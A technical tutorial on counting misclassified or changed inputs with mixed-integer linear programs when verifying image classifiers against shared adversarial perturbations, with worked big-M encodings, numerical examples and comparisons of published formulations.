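# Counting misclassified and changed inputs in mixed-integer verification of neural networks

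## Neural network verification as a mixed-integer program

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in some set. The best-studied case is an image classifier facing an adversary, who alters an image slightly to make the network misclassify it. Most verifiers check one image at a time to determine whether any small alteration can succeed. For a batch of images, one can also ask how many a single attack can make the network misclassify. Proving that the maximum is 7 requires finding an attack that causes 7 misclassifications and proving that no attack causes more.

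A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can state this question exactly. A MILP is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must take integer values. In a program for a neural network, variables restricted to 0 or 1 indicate which neurons are switched on. Another such variable for each input can indicate whether the network misclassifies that input, and the sum of these variables is the number of misclassified inputs. The program needs a description of the network and of the adversary's options, which researchers worked out for single inputs.

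### Scores, margins and perturbation sets

A classifier with K classes turns an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, into K scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) and predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks end in a softmax layer, which converts scores into probabilities. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, leave that layer out of the program, because the largest score always becomes the largest probability. For an input whose correct class is c, the margin against another class k is

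m_k(x) = f_c(x) − f_k(x).

The input is misclassified when some margin is zero or negative, so it is enough to check the smallest of the K − 1 margins. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, which counts a tie as a misclassification. Pham and colleagues count a tie as correct.

The perturbation set contains all the changes to the input that the adversary may make. Three kinds recur in the literature:

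- In an L-infinity ball of radius ε, every feature may move by up to ε. The constraints −ε ≤ x′_j − x_j ≤ ε, one pair for each feature j of the altered input x′, are already linear.
- In an L1 ball of radius ε, the absolute changes may add up to at most ε. This becomes linear with one extra variable d_j per feature, the constraints −d_j ≤ x′_j − x_j ≤ d_j, and a limit of ε on the sum of the d_j.
- In an L0 ball of radius k, at most k features may change, each by any amount. Linear constraints on continuous variables cannot express this, and the program needs a 0-1 variable for each feature.

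These sets have very different shapes. For a 28 × 28 image with 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity radius of 0.1 lets the pixel values change by a total of up to 78.4. An L1 radius of 5, close to the value Pham and colleagues chose, lets the adversary turn five black pixels white or shift all 784 by about 0.006. In both cases, the program also keeps every altered pixel between 0 and 1.

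A network is robust at x if all margins stay positive for every x′ in the perturbation set.

### A ReLU as four linear constraints

Each neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer with fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. In the networks that suit MILP best, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Let x now stand for the neuron's incoming sum and y for its output, so that y = max(0, x), and suppose that l ≤ x ≤ u for every input in the perturbation set. If u ≤ 0 the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0 it always equals x. Such a neuron is stable and needs no integer variable. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and four constraints with one binary variable a describe it exactly:

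- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ u·a

Take l = −2 and u = 3. The table works through x = 1 and x = −1 with both values of a.

| Constraint | x = 1, a = 1 | x = 1, a = 0 | x = −1, a = 1 | x = −1, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ x | y ≥ 1 | y ≥ 1 | y ≥ −1 | y ≥ −1 |
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≤ x + 2(1 − a) | y ≤ 1 | y ≤ 3 | y ≤ −1 | y ≤ 1 |
| y ≤ 3a | y ≤ 3 | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ 3 | y ≤ 0 |
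| Outcome | y = 1 | no solution | no solution | y = 0 |

For x = 1 only a = 1 is feasible, for x = −1 only a = 0 is feasible, and the output is correct in both cases. For x = 0 both values of a are feasible, and both give y = 0. The two constraints that contain a are big-M constraints, in which a binary variable switches the constraint on or off using a large constant M. Here l and u take the place of M.

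Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, wrote whole networks in an equivalent form and used them to construct adversarial images, sometimes limiting how much each pixel could change. Their digit classifiers had between 24 and 70 hidden neurons. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave the four constraints above with a proof and applied the method to a network with 107,496 ReLUs. They could do so because only about 1,906 of those neurons were unstable on average when the input had to stay near a given image.

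Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute the bounds l and u. For example, if x = 2p − q and both p and q lie between 0 and 1, then x lies between −1 and 2. Repeating this over many layers gives loose bounds, because the method does not account for the fact that neurons in the same layer depend on the same input. Solving a small linear program for each neuron gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and use linear programs only for neurons that are still unstable under the interval bounds.

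Loose bounds slow the solver, but wrong bounds can make the proof invalid. Suppose the incoming sum in the example can reach 3, but u is set to 0.5. At x = 1, the constraints are then y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0.5, which no y satisfies. The program therefore excludes every input that drives the neuron to 1, including any attacks among them, and the solver may certify a network that is open to attack.

### Two standard problems for a single input

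The *minimum-distance problem* is to find the misclassified input x′ closest to the original input x. It minimises the distance from x to x′ subject to m_k(x′) ≤ 0 for some wrong class k. For L1 distance, the objective is the sum of the variables d_j. For L-infinity distance, it is a single variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature. The optimum is the smallest change that suffices for an attack.

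The scores vary continuously with the input, so the closest misclassified point normally sits exactly where a margin is zero, and whether such a tie counts as an error depends on the convention. Fischetti and Jo avoided ties by requiring the wrong class to score at least 20% above every other class.

The *minimum-margin problem* fixes the perturbation set and minimises m_k(x′) over it. A positive optimum for every wrong class k proves that the network is robust at x. If the optimum is zero or negative for some k, the solution contains an input that the network misclassifies. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, state this version for an L-infinity ball. Pham and colleagues reverse the sign and maximise f_k − f_c over an L1 ball, also for one wrong class at a time. Ten classes would require nine programs per image, but bounds on the scores often show that a class can never have the highest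 score, which makes its program unnecessary. For one of the digit classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues, such bounds eliminated 6.57 classes per image on average. Repeating the robustness check in a binary search over the radius gives the minimum distance.

One objective is a length and the other is a difference between scores, so neither is a count. Summing the margins over a batch does not count misclassified inputs either. Suppose one attack leaves three inputs with margins of −10, 1 and 1, and another leaves them with margins of −0.1 each. The sums are −8 and −0.3, so minimising the sum selects the attack that causes one misclassification over the attack that causes three.

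Repeating the single-input check over a test set gives a count of the inputs that can be misclassified. For one convolutional network, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example within L-infinity radius 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images of handwritten digits, and certified the rest as robust at that radius. However, each image is tested against its own worst perturbation, and a single attack shared by all the images may cause far fewer misclassifications.

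### How a solver reaches a proof

Letting every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1 turns the MILP into a linear program, its **linear relaxation**, which solvers handle far more easily. Every solution of the MILP is also a solution of the relaxation, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true one. It can be well below, because the relaxation allows outputs that the neuron never produces. For the neuron with l = −2 and u = 3, an incoming sum of 1 permits any y from 1 to 1.8, and a sum of −1 permits any y from 0 to 0.6. Replacing both constants with a single M = 3 raises the upper ends to 2 and 1. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, observe that the strength of the relaxation often predicts a problem's difficulty better than the number of variables does. The measurements of Tjeng and colleagues are consistent with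 this. When they used one symmetric constant, the mean solving time per image rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds, and the time spent computing bounds rose even more. Xu and colleagues attribute the encoding to Tjeng and colleagues but restate it with one symmetric constant, so a reader who copies their version needs to restore l and u to get the tighter relaxation.

**Branch and bound** closes the gap between the relaxation and the true problem. The solver first solves the relaxation. If the solution has a = 0.6 for some neuron, the solver creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and solves the relaxation of each. It keeps splitting subproblems whose solutions still contain fractional values of a. It discards a subproblem that has no solution, or whose relaxed minimum is no better than a value it has already achieved. The number of subproblems can double with every unstable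 neuron. Exact verification is NP-hard, as Li and colleagues note, and all known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Typical cases can be much easier. On one of their networks, Tjeng and colleagues settled more than 95% of the images without any branching.

The **incumbent** is the best feasible solution that the solver has found so far. In the minimum-margin problem, it is an altered input together with its margin, so the true minimum is at most that margin. Incumbents take little computation to find in these programs. Fischetti and Jo point out that any input within its bounds, even a random one, determines all the remaining variables, which can be computed by running the network on it. An altered input from a fast gradient-based attack can therefore serve as the first incumbent. Once the incumbent's margin is zero or negative, a robustness proof is impossible, and anyone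 can confirm the attack by running the network on that input.

The **solver bound** is the solver's proven limit on how good any solution can be. When minimising, it is a lower limit, and it rises as the solver splits or discards the subproblems with the lowest relaxed minima. The true minimum margin lies between the solver bound and the incumbent. A proof of robustness needs only a solver bound above zero. If the solver runs out of time with a bound of 0.2 and an incumbent of 0.8, the network is robust, although its exact minimum margin is unknown. If the bound is −0.5 with the same incumbent, robustness is undecided. When maximising, as in the search for the most damaging attack on a batch, the solver bound is an upper limit.

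The gap between the two values depends heavily on whether careful bounds on each neuron are computed beforehand. Fischetti and Jo allowed the solver 300 seconds per image on their largest network, which had 70 hidden neurons. Without careful bounds, the solver finished 7% of the cases, and the average gap was 71.8%. With them, it finished 67%, and the average gap fell to 11.4%.

A verifier is **sound** if it never certifies a false property. The MILP method is sound in exact arithmetic whenever the bounds on the neurons are valid, but solvers and networks use floating-point numbers, which round. Rounding and programming errors can both make an implementation unsound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of thirteen tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including the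 winner, which had one. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

A verifier is **complete** if, given enough time, it certifies every property that holds. Branch and bound over the exact encoding is complete, since it eventually either finds an attack or rules all of them out. A time limit removes that guarantee. In one set of measurements in the competition report, the winning tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions on six networks trained for certifiability. It left 2,994 questions unanswered, including 14.33% of those on one network.

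### Replacing the network with a linear bound

Most of the binary variables disappear if the program stops describing the network exactly. Bound-propagation methods pass linear inequalities through the network layer by layer and arrive at a vector w and a constant b such that

m_k(x′) ≥ w·x′ + b for every x′ in the perturbation set.

Over an L-infinity ball of radius ε around x, the right-hand side has the closed-form minimum w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). If this minimum is positive, class k cannot score higher than the correct class anywhere in the ball, and the proof needs no branching.

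Linear bounds lose precision. Suppose the earlier neuron, whose incoming sum x lies between −2 and 3, has output y, and the margin is y − 0.5x + 0.5. The margin's true minimum is 0.5, at x = 0. A linear bound replaces y with a straight line below the ReLU. With the line y ≥ x, the margin's lower bound becomes 0.5x + 0.5, which falls to −0.5 at x = −2, so the proof fails although the property holds. The line y ≥ 0.5x gives exactly 0.5. Current tools search for good slopes automatically, but one choice of slopes has to work for the whole perturbation set, and in a network with many neurons some precision is usually still lost.

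How much remains varies with the network. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best bound from methods without branching was less than half the true minimum L-infinity distance. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that relies on such bounds for its proofs, proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. Part of the difference arises because SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues count 17 for SuperSimple and 24 for α,β-CROWN.

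The leading tools combine the two approaches. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on graphics processors and uses them in branch and bound. For smaller networks, it solves a MILP using neuron bounds from propagation. Xu and colleagues show that the MILP encoding needs only about half the usual binary variables for the last hidden layer, and they report timeout rates up to 22% lower than those of MIPVerify, the tool that Tjeng and colleagues released.

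Linear bounds simplify a program that counts misclassified inputs over a batch. An exact program needs a copy of the network for every input, each with binary variables for its own unstable neurons, whereas a linear bound reduces each copy to one inequality per wrong class. The bound may be negative where the true margin is positive, but never the reverse. The program may therefore count a safe input as misclassified, but it cannot miss an input that the attack causes the network to misclassify. An upper limit on the number of misclassified inputs stays valid, though it may be too high, and an attack that the program proposes may be harmless on the actual network.

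## Writing "this input is misclassified" as a binary variable

Suppose an attack adds the same perturbation δ to each of n inputs, where δ can be any vector in a set Δ. Let m_ij(δ) be the margin of input i against wrong class j after the attack. The margin can appear in a linear constraint whether the program describes the network exactly or replaces the margin with a linear bound a_ij·δ + b_ij. The condition that *some* margin of input i is zero or negative is harder to express, because only one of several inequalities has to hold. The program needs an indicator variable c_i, equal to 1 if the network misclassifies input i and 0 otherwise, and constraints that link c_i to the margins.

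A big-M constraint enforces this link in one direction only. When the program maximises the number of errors, the constraint must keep c_i at 0 if the network classifies the input correctly. When the program minimises that number, the constraint must force c_i to 1 if the network misclassifies the input.

### Maximising the number of errors

The program uses a second kind of binary variable, s_ij, which equals 1 when the program names class j as the one that beats the correct class on input i. It maximises c_1 + … + c_n over all δ in Δ, subject to:

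- m_ij(δ) ≤ M_ij(1 − s_ij) for every input i and wrong class j
- c_i ≤ Σ_j s_ij for every input i

The constant M_ij must be at least the maximum of m_ij(δ) over Δ. If s_ij = 0, the first constraint becomes m_ij(δ) ≤ M_ij, which then holds for every allowed δ. If s_ij = 1, it becomes m_ij(δ) ≤ 0.

If c_i = 1, the second constraint requires s_ij = 1 for at least one class j, and the first then makes the margin against that class zero or negative. The program therefore cannot count a correctly classified input as misclassified.

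The encoding can fail to count an input that the network misclassifies, since c_i = 0 satisfies the constraints for every δ. Maximisation prevents this at the optimum, because whenever some margin m_ij(δ) is zero or negative, setting s_ij = 1 and c_i = 1 is feasible and raises the objective by 1. The optimal value is therefore exactly the largest number of errors that any δ in Δ causes. An incumbent from an unfinished run may still undercount the errors its δ causes, but running the network on that δ gives the correct number.

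### Four inputs and one shared number

Suppose a two-class classifier receives four inputs, and the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1. The margins of inputs 1 to 4 are 0.5 + δ, 0.4 − δ, 0.8 − δ and 0.9 + δ, respectively. The network classifies all four inputs correctly at δ = 0. A negative δ lowers the margins of inputs 1 and 4, and a positive δ lowers those of inputs 2 and 3.

With only one wrong class, s_ij becomes s_i. The smallest valid M for each input is its largest margin.

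| Input | Largest margin | Constraint | Meaning when s_i = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, at δ = 1 | 0.5 + δ ≤ 1.5(1 − s₁) | δ ≤ −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.4, at δ = −1 | 0.4 − δ ≤ 1.4(1 − s₂) | δ ≥ 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8, at δ = −1 | 0.8 − δ ≤ 1.8(1 − s₃) | δ ≥ 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.9, at δ = 1 | 0.9 + δ ≤ 1.9(1 − s₄) | δ ≤ −0.9 |

The rest of the program consists of the objective c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄, the constraints c₁ ≤ s₁, c₂ ≤ s₂, c₃ ≤ s₃ and c₄ ≤ s₄, the limits −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1, and the requirement that all eight indicator variables be 0 or 1.

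If M is too small for one input, it can restrict the perturbation for every input, because all four share δ. Suppose every M is 1. Input 3 then requires 0.8 − δ ≤ 1 when s₃ = 0 and δ ≥ 0.8 when s₃ = 1, so δ is at least −0.2 in both cases. That rules out s₄ = 1, and with s₄ = 0 input 4 requires 0.9 + δ ≤ 1, so δ is at most 0.1. Every input has a positive margin when δ is between −0.2 and 0.1. The solver would therefore report a maximum of 0 errors as proven optimal, although the true maximum is 2.

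Bounds on the margins give valid constants. The largest value of a linear bound a_ij·δ + b_ij over an L-infinity ball of radius ε is b_ij plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a_ij. In an exact program, subtracting a lower bound on the wrong class's score from an upper bound on the correct class's score gives a valid constant.

As with a single input, the same bounds can rule out some classes. If a margin stays positive on all of Δ, its s_ij can be removed, and if all margins of an input stay positive, the whole input can be removed. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, first run an ordinary single-input verifier on the batch, remove every input it proves robust, and add the number removed back to the count of correct predictions. They prove that this leaves the worst-case count unchanged. In the four-input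 example, no input can be removed, because each input is misclassified under some δ.

### Minimising the number of errors

To find the smallest number of errors that any δ leaves, the program needs the opposite implication: if some margin is zero or negative, then c_i = 1. One set of constraints is enough, and it does not use s_ij:

m_ij(δ) ≥ κ − M′_ij c_i for every input i and wrong class j.

Here κ is a small positive number. If c_i = 0, every margin of input i must be at least κ, so the network classifies the input correctly. If c_i = 1, the constraint must hold for every allowed δ, which requires M′_ij to be at least κ minus the smallest value of m_ij(δ) on Δ. With κ = 0.01, the four inputs give:

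- 0.5 + δ ≥ 0.01 − 0.51c₁
- 0.4 − δ ≥ 0.01 − 0.61c₂
- 0.8 − δ ≥ 0.01 − 0.21c₃
- 0.9 + δ ≥ 0.01 − 0.11c₄

The constraint uses κ because MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities. With κ = 0, an input whose margin is exactly zero could have c_i = 0, and the minimisation would count it as correct. With a positive κ, the program counts a margin between 0 and κ as an error, so the minimum may be too high. A tiny κ does not avoid this problem, because solvers allow small violations of every constraint and κ must exceed that tolerance to have any effect.

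A common mistake is to take the program for the maximum and only change "maximise" to "minimise". Setting every c_i and s_ij to 0 satisfies those constraints for every δ, so the minimum is 0 for any network. The four-input example would not reveal the error, because its true minimum is also 0. If the first margin were −2 + δ, which is negative for every allowed δ, the true minimum would be 1, but the faulty program would still return 0. The reverse mistake is to maximise with only the constraints for the minimum. Every c_i can then be 1, so the result wrongly implies that one attack can make the network misclassify the whole batch.

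| Objective | What the constraints must guarantee | Result if they guarantee only the converse |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise errors, or minimise correct predictions | c_i = 1 only if some margin is zero or negative | n errors |
| Minimise errors, or maximise correct predictions | c_i = 0 only if all margins are positive | 0 errors |

Fixing the margins to constants is a quick way to test an implementation. The minimum number of errors must be n when every margin is −1, and the maximum must be 0 when every margin is 1.

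Including both sets of constraints can exclude perturbations that the adversary is allowed to use. At δ = 0.395, input 2 has a margin of 0.005. The constraints for the maximum forbid c₂ = 1 because the margin is positive, and those for the minimum forbid c₂ = 0 because the margin is below 0.01, so the program excludes this δ. An input whose margin stayed at 0.005 on all of Δ would make the program infeasible. If a model needs both implications, for instance because the count also appears in a constraint, both should use the same threshold κ, so that s_ij = 1 requires m_ij(δ) ≤ κ and c_i = 0 requires m_ij(δ) ≥ κ. Every δ is then feasible, and the count treats margins below κ as errors.

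### The encoding of Zeng and colleagues

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, certify networks against a universal perturbation, which is one perturbation added unchanged to every input in a batch. They use linear lower bounds on the margins and count correct predictions where the program above counts errors. Write L_ij for the bound a_ij·δ + b_ij. Their Theorem 1 minimises the average of the binary variables q_1, …, q_n over an L-infinity ball, subject to:

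- −τ(1 − q_i) ≤ Σ_j L_ij s_ij ≤ τ q_i for every input i
- Σ_j s_ij = 1 for every input i
- L_ij s_ij − τ(1 − s_ij) ≤ L_ik for every input i and all wrong classes j and k

The variable q_i equals 1 if input i is certifiably correct, meaning that all its linear bounds are positive at δ. A value of 0 does not prove that the input is misclassified. The variable s_ij marks the hardest class, the one with the lowest bound, and the equation makes the program mark exactly one class per input. The constant τ must be at least as large as the sum of |L_ij| over the wrong classes, for every input and every allowed δ.

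The last set of constraints forces the program to mark the class with the lowest bound. For the marked class j, they require L_ij ≤ L_ik for every other class k. For an unmarked class, they only require −τ ≤ L_ik, which always holds. The sum in the first line then equals the lowest bound, which must lie between 0 and τ if q_i = 1 and between −τ and 0 if q_i = 0. For example, if the bounds are 0.3 and −0.1, the program must mark the second class, so the sum is −0.1 and q_i must be 0.

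As printed, this is not yet a mixed-integer *linear* program. L_ij contains δ, so L_ij s_ij multiplies a continuous variable by a binary one. The appendix proves that the program has the same optimum as the counting problem it replaces, but it leaves the products in place, and the paper says only that Gurobi, a commercial solver, solves the program. Anyone who rebuilds it as a MILP has to remove them. Three sets of linear constraints have the same effect, together with the equation Σ_j s_ij = 1:

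- L_ij ≥ −τ(1 − q_i) for every j
- L_ij ≤ τ q_i + τ(1 − s_ij) for every j
- L_ij − τ(1 − s_ij) ≤ L_ik for every j and k

The same τ suffices because it is at least |L_ij| + |L_ik| for any two classes. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) encodes the maximum of several numbers similarly, with one binary variable per candidate, exactly one of which equals 1, and no products.

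Minimisation makes most of these constraints unnecessary. The lower limit on L_ij stops q_i from being 1 when a bound is negative, but minimising already sets q_i to 0 wherever the constraints allow. The comparison between classes forces the mark onto the hardest class, but a zero or negative bound for any class is enough to allow q_i = 0. The program therefore needs only L_ij ≤ τ q_i + τ(1 − s_ij) and the equation. With c_i = 1 − q_i, this gives the same optimum as the program for maximising errors, applied to the linear bounds. For ten classes, the reduced program has nine inequalities and one equation per input, while the full version has 72 comparisons between different classes alone. The advantage of the full version is that q_i correctly shows whether the bounds certify input i in every feasible solution, even a poor incumbent, except when the lowest bound is exactly zero.

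Using a single constant τ also weakens the linear relaxation, because τ is larger than some constraints need. In the four-input example, τ must be at least 1.9, so the constraint for input 1 becomes 0.5 + δ ≤ 1.9q₁, whereas a separate constant gives 0.5 + δ ≤ 1.5q₁. Both encodings use the same number of binary variables, one per input plus one per pair of input and wrong class, so a batch of 100 inputs with ten classes needs 1,000. As Zeng and colleagues point out, the number of binary variables does not depend on the size of the network.

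Banerjee and Singh extend the approach to several linear bounds on the same margin. A continuous variable o_ij must be at least as large as each bound, and the binary variable z_i equals 1 if the smallest o_ij for input i is zero or positive, a condition they leave in logical form. The constraints put no upper limit on o_ij. This is harmless when the program minimises the sum of the z_i, because low values of o_ij reduce the objective. But if the same constraints were used to maximise that sum, the solver could raise every o_ij until all inputs counted as correct, which is the trivial optimum again.

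### One program per wrong class or one for all

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) compares two methods for a single input. The usual method solves one integer program per wrong class, and the other solves a single program in which the wrong class is also a variable. In the paper's binarized networks, every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and every hidden neuron has two possible outputs.

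Let h_p be 0 or 1 according to the output of neuron p in the last hidden layer. Each class's score is a linear function of the h_p, and so is the lead f_t − f_c of a wrong class t over the correct class c. A binary variable z_t equals 1 for the class that the program selects, and the objective is the sum of z_t(f_t − f_c) over all wrong classes. This contains products z_t h_p of two binary variables. Kim and Luedtke replace each product with a new variable v_tp and add three conditions:

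- Σ_t z_t = 1
- Σ_t v_tp = h_p for every neuron p
- 0 ≤ v_tp ≤ z_t for every class t and neuron p

For every class the program does not select, z_t = 0 forces v_tp to 0. The sum then gives v_tp = h_p for the selected class, so v_tp equals the product in both cases. The objective is linear in z and v, and its maximum is the largest lead any wrong class can gain.

Both versions were tested on nine networks for handwritten digits, with ten images each and an L1 perturbation set. The single program had an hour per question, and the nine separate programs had 400 seconds each. On the smallest network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the single program reduced the average time from 153.1 to 29.4 seconds. On the largest, with four hidden layers, it reduced the average time from 2,852.2 to 710.8 seconds and the number of timeouts from 13 to 3 out of 18 questions. Across the nine networks,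 it was between 3.3 and 6.5 times as fast. Both versions verified the same average radius on the smallest network, 7.23, but on the largest the single program increased it from 0.64 to 2.17.

Part of the difference may come from how the test divided the hour. If one class needs 500 seconds, the separate-program approach times out, even if the other eight classes take only seconds. Running the nine programs in parallel would reduce the waiting time but not the total computation.

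Separate programs are impractical for a batch under a shared perturbation. The attack may push one input into class 3 and another into class 7, so covering all cases would take one program for every combination of wrong classes. With nine wrong classes per input, that is 6,561 programs for four inputs and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ for twenty. The variables s_ij encode the choice of wrong class for each input within one program. This formulation does not need Kim and Luedtke's product variables, because a count depends only on the sign of each margin, and a big-M constraint can test a sign without computing a product.

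### Ties and strict inequalities

The disagreement over ties extends to shared perturbations and binarized networks. Zeng and colleagues require the correct class to score strictly higher, as do Lazarus and Kochenderfer, so they count a tie as an error. Banerjee and Singh accept a tie as correct, as do Kim and Luedtke.

Whether ties count as errors can change the maximum count even when the scores vary continuously, because the best attack may lie exactly on a boundary. Suppose the limits in the four-input example were −0.8 ≤ δ ≤ 0.8. At δ = 0.8, input 2 has a margin of −0.4 and input 3 has a margin of exactly 0. The maximum is 2 errors if ties count as errors and 1 if they do not.

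Counting ties as errors is easier when maximising the number of errors. The correct class must then score *strictly* higher than every other, so an error is a non-strict inequality, m_ij(δ) ≤ 0, which solvers accept. The opposite rule requires m_ij(δ) < 0. Replacing this with m_ij(δ) ≤ −κ misses errors whose margins lie between −κ and 0, so the result may no longer be a valid upper limit. Keeping m_ij(δ) ≤ 0 can overstate the maximum but never understates it, and it covers any rule that the deployed software uses to break ties. Writing the logical condition in Banerjee and Singh's program with non-strict constraints has a similar effect. At a tie, z_i can be 0 or 1, and the minimisation sets it to 0. The count of correct predictions is then lower than their definition implies, but it is still a valid lower limit.

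Ties matter more in binarized networks, where whole-number scores often coincide. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each −1 or 1, so the sum is −2, 0 or 2. By the usual definition, the neuron outputs 1 if the sum is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Lazarus and Kochenderfer's constraints also allow −1 when the sum is 0. The program therefore includes everything the real network can do and a little more, so a proof of robustness remains valid. But a feasible solution may not be a real attack, although Lazarus and Kochenderfer treat every feasible solution as a counterexample. Exact zeros are less likely in their networks because batch normalisation rescales the sum before the neuron's output is computed.

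Kim and Luedtke avoid the ambiguity by rounding. In the two-input case, their constraints would require a sum of at least 0 for one output and at most −2 for the other. No possible sum lies between these bounds. Likewise, when margins are always whole numbers, setting κ = 1 replaces a strict inequality with an equivalent non-strict one.

### Wrong answers and changed answers

The margins so far compare every class with the true label. They can instead compare every class with the clean prediction, which is the class the network predicts at δ = 0. The constraints keep the same form, but c_i then indicates whether the prediction has changed, even if it changed from a wrong class to the correct one.

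A fifth input has margin −0.2 + δ for the true class, so the network misclassifies it at δ = 0. Its margin relative to the clean prediction is 0.2 − δ. At δ = −1, the network misclassifies inputs 1, 4 and 5, but only the predictions for inputs 1 and 4 have changed. At δ = 1, it misclassifies only inputs 2 and 3, but the predictions for inputs 2, 3 and 5 have changed. Both counts have a maximum of 3, but they reach it at opposite ends of the perturbation set.

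With more than two classes, a prediction can move from one wrong class to another, which is a change but not a new error. The number of errors under attack is at most the number of clean errors plus the number of changed predictions, so an upper bound on changes gives an upper bound on errors. The two definitions agree for inputs that the network classifies correctly at δ = 0. Keeping only these inputs in the batch avoids having to choose between the definitions, provided that the size of the reduced batch is reported with the count.

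Published figures that use true labels combine inputs the network already misclassifies with inputs whose classification an attack can change. Lazarus and Kochenderfer verified 88.24% of their samples for a binarized digit classifier at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, with no timeouts. The network's ordinary accuracy was 95.6%. If both figures refer to the same images, those misclassified without any attack account for 4.4 of the 11.76 percentage points that failed verification.

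## What the maximum and the minimum of a count each prove

For a perturbation δ in the set Δ, let E(δ) = c₁(δ) + … + c_n(δ) be the number of inputs in the batch that the network misclassifies. Over the whole set, this number has a maximum W and a minimum B, and each of them combines two statements:

- W = 7 means that every allowed δ causes at most 7 errors, and that some allowed δ causes exactly 7.
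- B = 2 means that every allowed δ leaves at least 2 errors, and that some allowed δ leaves exactly 2.

The statement about every δ is the certificate. For W, it is a robustness guarantee that at least n − W predictions are correct whichever perturbation the adversary picks. For B, it shows that at least B predictions are wrong even under the most favourable allowed perturbation.

If B = 0, the lower bound is trivial, because no count is negative. A minimum of 0 proves only that at least one perturbation in Δ causes no misclassifications. Another perturbation in Δ may still make the network misclassify the whole batch.

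Most perturbation sets contain δ = 0, which leaves the inputs unchanged. For these sets, the minimum B cannot exceed the number of errors the network makes without an attack. If the network classifies every input in the batch correctly at δ = 0, B is 0 whether or not the network is robust, and running the network once on the batch proves this without a solver.

B is informative when someone picks δ to help the network. Suppose an engineer may shift the brightness of a batch of photographs by one common amount. If B = 3, every permitted shift leaves at least three errors. B can also matter when Δ excludes zero, for instance because a camera always brightens its images by 5% to 10%. B is then the number of errors in the best case.

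### "Minimise" can mean either problem

The number of correct predictions is n − E(δ), so its minimum is n − W and its maximum is n − B. Minimising correct predictions is therefore the same problem as maximising errors, and solving it gives the robustness guarantee. Minimising errors gives the lower bound on the number of errors.

Papers on universal perturbations formulate the same worst case as either a minimum of correct predictions or a maximum of errors. Zeng and colleagues minimise the share of correct predictions. Banerjee and Singh do the same for one application and maximise errors for another, in which a two-class network reads a string of binary digits from a list of images. The objective in the second application is the Hamming distance between the true string and the string the network reads, which is the number of misread digits, E(δ). For one network and an L-infinity radius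 of 0.3, their upper limit on this distance averaged 3 over ten lists of 20 images, which guarantees an average of at least 17 correct digits per list.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, define the worst case as the smallest number γ such that every δ in the ball changes at most a share γ of the predictions. Because the condition must hold for every δ, this minimum over γ equals the largest share of predictions that any single δ changes.

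The guarantee depends on which δ the optimisation selects. If it selects the most harmful δ, the result is an upper bound on the damage from every other δ, whereas the result for the least harmful δ gives no such bound.

### The four-input example solved

The four margins, 0.5 + δ, 0.4 − δ, 0.8 − δ and 0.9 + δ, reach zero at δ = −0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and −0.9. These thresholds divide the range from −1 to 1 into five parts.

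| Range of δ | Misclassified inputs | E(δ) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ δ ≤ −0.9 | 1 and 4 | 2 |
| −0.9 < δ ≤ −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 < δ < 0.4 | none | 0 |
| 0.4 ≤ δ < 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 ≤ δ ≤ 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |

So W = 2 and B = 0. A **sample-wise certificate** is a guarantee computed for each input separately, as if each could receive its own perturbation. It certifies 0 of the 4 inputs, because each has some δ that makes the network misclassify it. A **collective certificate** is a guarantee on how many predictions stay correct under one shared attack. It certifies 2 of the 4.

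The collective certificate does not identify which two inputs the network classifies correctly. They are inputs 2 and 3 at δ = −1, and inputs 1 and 4 at δ = 1. The certificate therefore does not guarantee that input 3 in particular is classified correctly.

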